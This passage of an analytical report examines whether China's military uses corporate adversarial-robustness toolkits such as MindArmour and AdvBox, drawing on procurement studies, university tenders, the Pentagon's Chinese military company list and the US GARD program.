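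The distinction matters because MindSpore computes gradients itself, so a researcher can write FGSM or PGD for it in a few lines without MindArmour. Better evidence would be an import of the mindarmour package in the published code, or the package's version number in the description of the experiment. Either would show that the researchers had used the toolkit in an experiment, even if they didn't cite it.

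## What procurement records and official statements show about military use

There is no known tender, contract award or acceptance document in which the PLA or a state arms company names MindArmour, AdvBox, EasyRobust or AI-Infra-Guard, or requires Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent to test a model's robustness. The US Defense Department lists all four as Chinese military companies, but the listings apply to the companies, not their software. How much the lack of such documents means depends on which documents the PLA publishes and which kinds of use would appear in them.

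### Samples of PLA purchasing

A military purchase typically produces a request that describes what the buyer wants, an award notice that names the winner, and an acceptance report on whether the delivery met the requirements. A test tool could be named in the request, but would most likely be named in the acceptance report. The main studies of the PLA's AI purchases cover only requests and award notices.

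Two of the three studies come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers award notices, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers requests. The third, *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), comes from Datenna, a commercial data company.

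| Study | Sample | How the researchers picked it |
|---|---|---|
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 award notices, 2023–2024 | Keywords and a language model |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 requests, 2023–2024 | Keywords and a language model |
| Datenna | 1,617 tenders, from over 850,000 records since 2020 | The words 智能 and 智慧, roughly "intelligent" and "smart" |

The count depends heavily on how requests are selected. CSET included anything that might support AI, such as data collection and specialized chips, and found more than five times as many requests in two years as Datenna found in a longer period. A search of titles for Datenna's two words would miss a tender titled "evaluation of the adversarial robustness of target recognition algorithms", because the Chinese title would contain neither word.

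None of the samples includes classified documents. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system, and they think the PLA publishes its requests partly to reach companies outside the traditional arms industry. The average contract in McFaul and colleagues' sample was worth about $256,000, counting only the 2,090 notices that gave a value. A contract requiring a missile maker to prove that its target recognition model resists attack would probably not appear in these samples.

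Still, the PLA's public requests are often specific. Some asked for language models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, or for chips designed by Nvidia and AMD. Another asked for a testing tool, to check whether encryption withstands quantum computers. Probasco and colleagues' chapters on surveillance, communications and cyber operations mention none of the four toolkits.

The requests for face recognition come closest to a robustness requirement. At least one asked for cameras with an erroneous capture rate below one in 10 million and up to 97% accuracy on faces turned 60 degrees to the side. Another asked for "anti-spoofing features", which usually means the system can tell a live face from a photograph or a mask. Turning the face is a natural change rather than an adversarial one, and a camera could meet both numerical targets and still misidentify someone wearing glasses with an adversarial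 pattern.

Probasco and colleagues describe themes rather than count requests by technique, so they could have left out a single request for adversarial testing. Outsiders can't check, because the requests are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually. CSET could check its own sample by searching for the four toolkits' names and for 对抗样本, the Chinese term for "adversarial example".

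Award notices mainly show who supplies the PLA and are less informative about tools. In McFaul and colleagues' sample, 11 of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties. If Huawei won a contract for servers or Baidu one for maps, the notice would show that the company does business with the PLA but would provide no information about MindArmour or AdvBox.

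### Three tenders from a PLA university

Individual tenders show what a requirement for robustness testing might look like. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), whose researchers reviewed ten robustness toolkits in 2022, publishes many tenders of its own.

The most relevant is the National University of Defense Technology's *比价文件* (2026), a request for price quotations from July 2026. The university wanted an outside company to assess the cybersecurity of an imaging detection system and to help prepare the report for its design approval review, the step at which the military fixes a product's design. This is close to qualification as defined in the first section. The contractor had 30 days to do the following:

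- review documents, source code, configurations and the network's structure
- scan computers, operating systems, databases and storage for vulnerabilities
- carry out a penetration test that simulates typical attacks
- repeat the tests after the developers fix the flaws, and write a report

The university named two standards for this work, one on cybersecurity tests of military equipment and one on the same tests of arms industry products. None of the tasks involves altered images, adversarial accuracy or a perturbation budget. Of the four companies' toolkits, only AI-Infra-Guard does similar testing, but its scanner looks for flaws in AI software, not in databases or storage systems generally.

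This is only one tender, and it does not make clear whether the system uses machine learning. The university may also have bought a separate test of the recognition algorithm. But the tender shows that an outside security assessment of an imaging system before design approval can omit testing for adversarial examples.

An earlier tender, the National University of Defense Technology's *需求参数公示* (2024), sets the kind of numerical limits a robustness requirement would need. The software had to load static pages within one second and serve at least 1,000 users at once, measured on the buyer's own test equipment. The supplier also had to follow a military guide to safe software design and make the product work with operating systems from a catalogue of approved domestic military software and hardware. An entry for MindSpore or MindArmour in such a catalogue would count as formal approval of the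 software, but not of any model tested with it.

Even for teaching and data collection software, the National University of Defense Technology would give the winning bidder its detailed coding standards only after both sides had signed a confidentiality agreement, according to its *软件开发服务采购项目需求参数公示* (2025). If a teaching platform's coding standards are confidential, the test specification for a target recognition model may well be too. A reader of the public notice would then see that standards existed but not whether they required a particular toolkit.

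### The Pentagon's list

The US Defense Department lists "Chinese military companies" under Section 1260H of a 2021 defense law. To be listed, according to the Federal Register notice (2026), a company must meet the law's definition of a Chinese military company, do commercial business, and operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The definition covers direct suppliers of the PLA and companies with certain ties to the Chinese state. Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist* reported that the June 2026 edition names 188 companies.

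| Company | On the list since | Company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 2021 | Has long denied that the Chinese military controls it |
| Tencent | January 2025 | Said it intended to challenge the listing |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Denies military ties and has sued |
| Baidu | June 2026 | Rejects the designation |

For Alibaba and Baidu, the Pentagon cited an indirect affiliation with the commission that supervises China's state-owned companies, and contributions to "military-civil fusion" through projects with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to the US law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies into military modernization. Mint described the argument as not requiring a direct relationship between the company and the military. Neither ground involves EasyRobust or AdvBox.

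A listing bars the Pentagon from contracting with the company and, from 2027, from buying its products through third parties, but it isn't a formal sanction. Alibaba said there was "no basis" for its inclusion and denied being part of any military-civil fusion strategy, according to Ynetnews' *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties*.

Alibaba sued the Pentagon later in June, accusing it of putting the company on its China military blacklist without evidence (Dang, 2026, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*). On October 26, 2026, a federal judge barred the government from withholding Pentagon contracts from companies for sharing lobbyists with Alibaba, but the order left Alibaba on the list (The Straits Times, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*).

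Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* reports that the judge wanted to examine the evidence behind the listing before ruling. If that evidence becomes public, it may be the most detailed official account of Alibaba's alleged military ties. It would be relevant to EasyRobust only if it described a military project that used the software.

A company's ties to the PLA do not establish whether the PLA uses its tools. Huawei could sell the PLA a great deal of equipment without any PLA laboratory installing MindArmour, and a PLA laboratory could download EasyRobust without any contact with Alibaba.

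### Baidu and the Ernie Bot paper

In January 2024, the *South China Morning Post* reported on a paper from the PLA's Information Engineering University, where Wan and colleagues developed their attack on radar recognition. For the paper, researchers had prompted Ernie Bot, Baidu's equivalent of ChatGPT, to write simulated military response plans for Libyan troops facing an American attack, according to The Week's *Tech firm Baidu denies report that its Ernie AI chatbot is linked* (2024).

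The newspaper at first described this as a "physical link" between Baidu and the PLA. Baidu's shares had their largest fall since 2022. The company replied that it "does not provide any customized services to the military" and that the researchers had used the public version, according to TechNode's *Baidu denies report of partnership with Chinese military organizations* (2024). The newspaper later removed the phrase.

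Baidu's denial is compatible with the paper. PLA researchers did experiment with a Baidu product, but they could have done so without Baidu's cooperation or knowledge. The same could be true of AdvBox. Ernie Bot ran as an online service, so Baidu could in principle have had records of the prompts, but someone who downloads AdvBox can run it on a closed network without Baidu learning anything about the tests.

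Baidu's denial is also limited. It responded to a report about the company's language model, and the statement that Baidu offers the military no customized services does not rule out military use without customization.

### A yardstick from the United States

The US military's involvement with IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is an example of documented adoption. In 2019, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program. The program paid teams to study why models are vulnerable, design defenses, and build a testbed for evaluating those defenses in realistic scenarios.

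The testbed is Armory, an open-source platform developed by the US contractor Two Six Technologies. The user chooses a dataset, a model, a defense and an attack, and Armory runs them in a packaged software environment so that another team can repeat the test. Many of its attacks come from ART. IBM took part in GARD, and ART's public code page acknowledges DARPA's support and gives a contract number.

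In December 2021, DARPA announced that the program's tools were available to the public. Besides Armory and ART, they included APRICOT (a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches from the research organization MITRE) and Google's training material on evaluating defenses.

ART was free software before GARD began, so DARPA needed no contract to use it. Records of DARPA's involvement exist because the agency paid IBM and others for further work. Comparable evidence in China would be a military grant number on MindArmour's code page, or a PLA-funded platform that uses MindArmour to generate attacks.

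GARD is also a limited precedent. Its evaluators used Armory to test research defenses. This goes further than researchers testing their own models, but it isn't a test of a system proposed for service. GARD doesn't show that the Pentagon accepted or rejected any weapon because of an ART score. DARPA publicizes much of its research, so the same program in China would probably leave fewer public traces.

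### Why there might be no record

How strongly the lack of a record counts against military use depends on how likely such use is to leave one. Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that at least one PLA laboratory tests models with one of the four toolkits. If such testing had a 90% chance of leaving a public record, finding none would lower the estimate to about 9%. If it had a 10% chance, the estimate would fall only to about 47%. An acceptance clause in a public tender would be fairly easy to find, but the use of a downloaded program inside a closed laboratory is much closer to the 10% case.

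Four explanations fit the missing record, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | Public notices that refer to unpublished test standards; named tools in leaked or later declassified reports |
| In-house or university tools | Contracts with universities for evaluation platforms; papers and manuals about those platforms |
| Free software | Lists of installed packages, test reports, questions from users on the code page, acknowledgments in papers |
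| No use | Complete test specifications for AI models that contain no adversarial tests, or that name other tools |

Some records are surely secret, as the confidentiality clause in NUDT's teaching software tender suggests. But secrecy explains the lack of test reports better than the lack of requests for testing. Probasco and colleagues were struck by how openly the PLA asked for tools for offensive cyber operations and orbital warfare. A buyer willing to publish those requests would have little reason to hide a request for robustness testing, though it might well hide the results, which would show an enemy how to fool the model.

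The case for in-house tools is stronger than the others in that the tools exist. Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons, describes its AISafety project as an effort to build quality standards for algorithms, a library of typical evaluation plans and a testing platform. MindArmour includes neither standards nor evaluation plans. The Seven Sons are also among the most frequent winners in McFaul and colleagues' sample, so the PLA already has a way to buy from them. However, Beihang's stated demonstrations are in image classification, sentiment analysis and speech recognition, and none is specifically military. AISafety is therefore a plausible alternative to the corporate toolkits, but not a documented one.

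Free software would leave the least evidence. Tsinghua University's *AI-Testing*, a library for testing models that process images, text or sound, is available from a public repository. After copying it and installing the supporting packages, a user can run a short program that attacks a small image classifier with FGSM. MindArmour is no harder to get. A company that won a PLA contract to build a recognition system could run MindArmour during development and mention it only in a technical file for the buyer. This would explain the missing contracts, but the same explanation would apply to any free program, so it is not evidence that the PLA uses these four in particular.

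Free downloads could easily explain how the military might experiment with these tools without contracts. They are a poorer explanation for a lack of documents if the military had a standing acceptance requirement, because suppliers would have to know which tool it would use on their models. Formal testing also needs a fixed version of the tool, written instructions and someone responsible for the results, and these tend to produce documents even when the software is free.

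The last possibility is that military testers don't use the four toolkits at all. The NUDT tender of July 2026 is consistent with this, and so is the conclusion by Li and colleagues, evaluation specialists at the university, that the field had no uniform method in 2022. Testers may concentrate on ordinary accuracy and cybersecurity, or treat adversarial attacks as a research problem that isn't ready for acceptance tests. Neither document rules out routine use of MindArmour by a laboratory elsewhere in the PLA. A published acceptance specification for a military recognition model, with its full list of tests, would be far better evidence than either.
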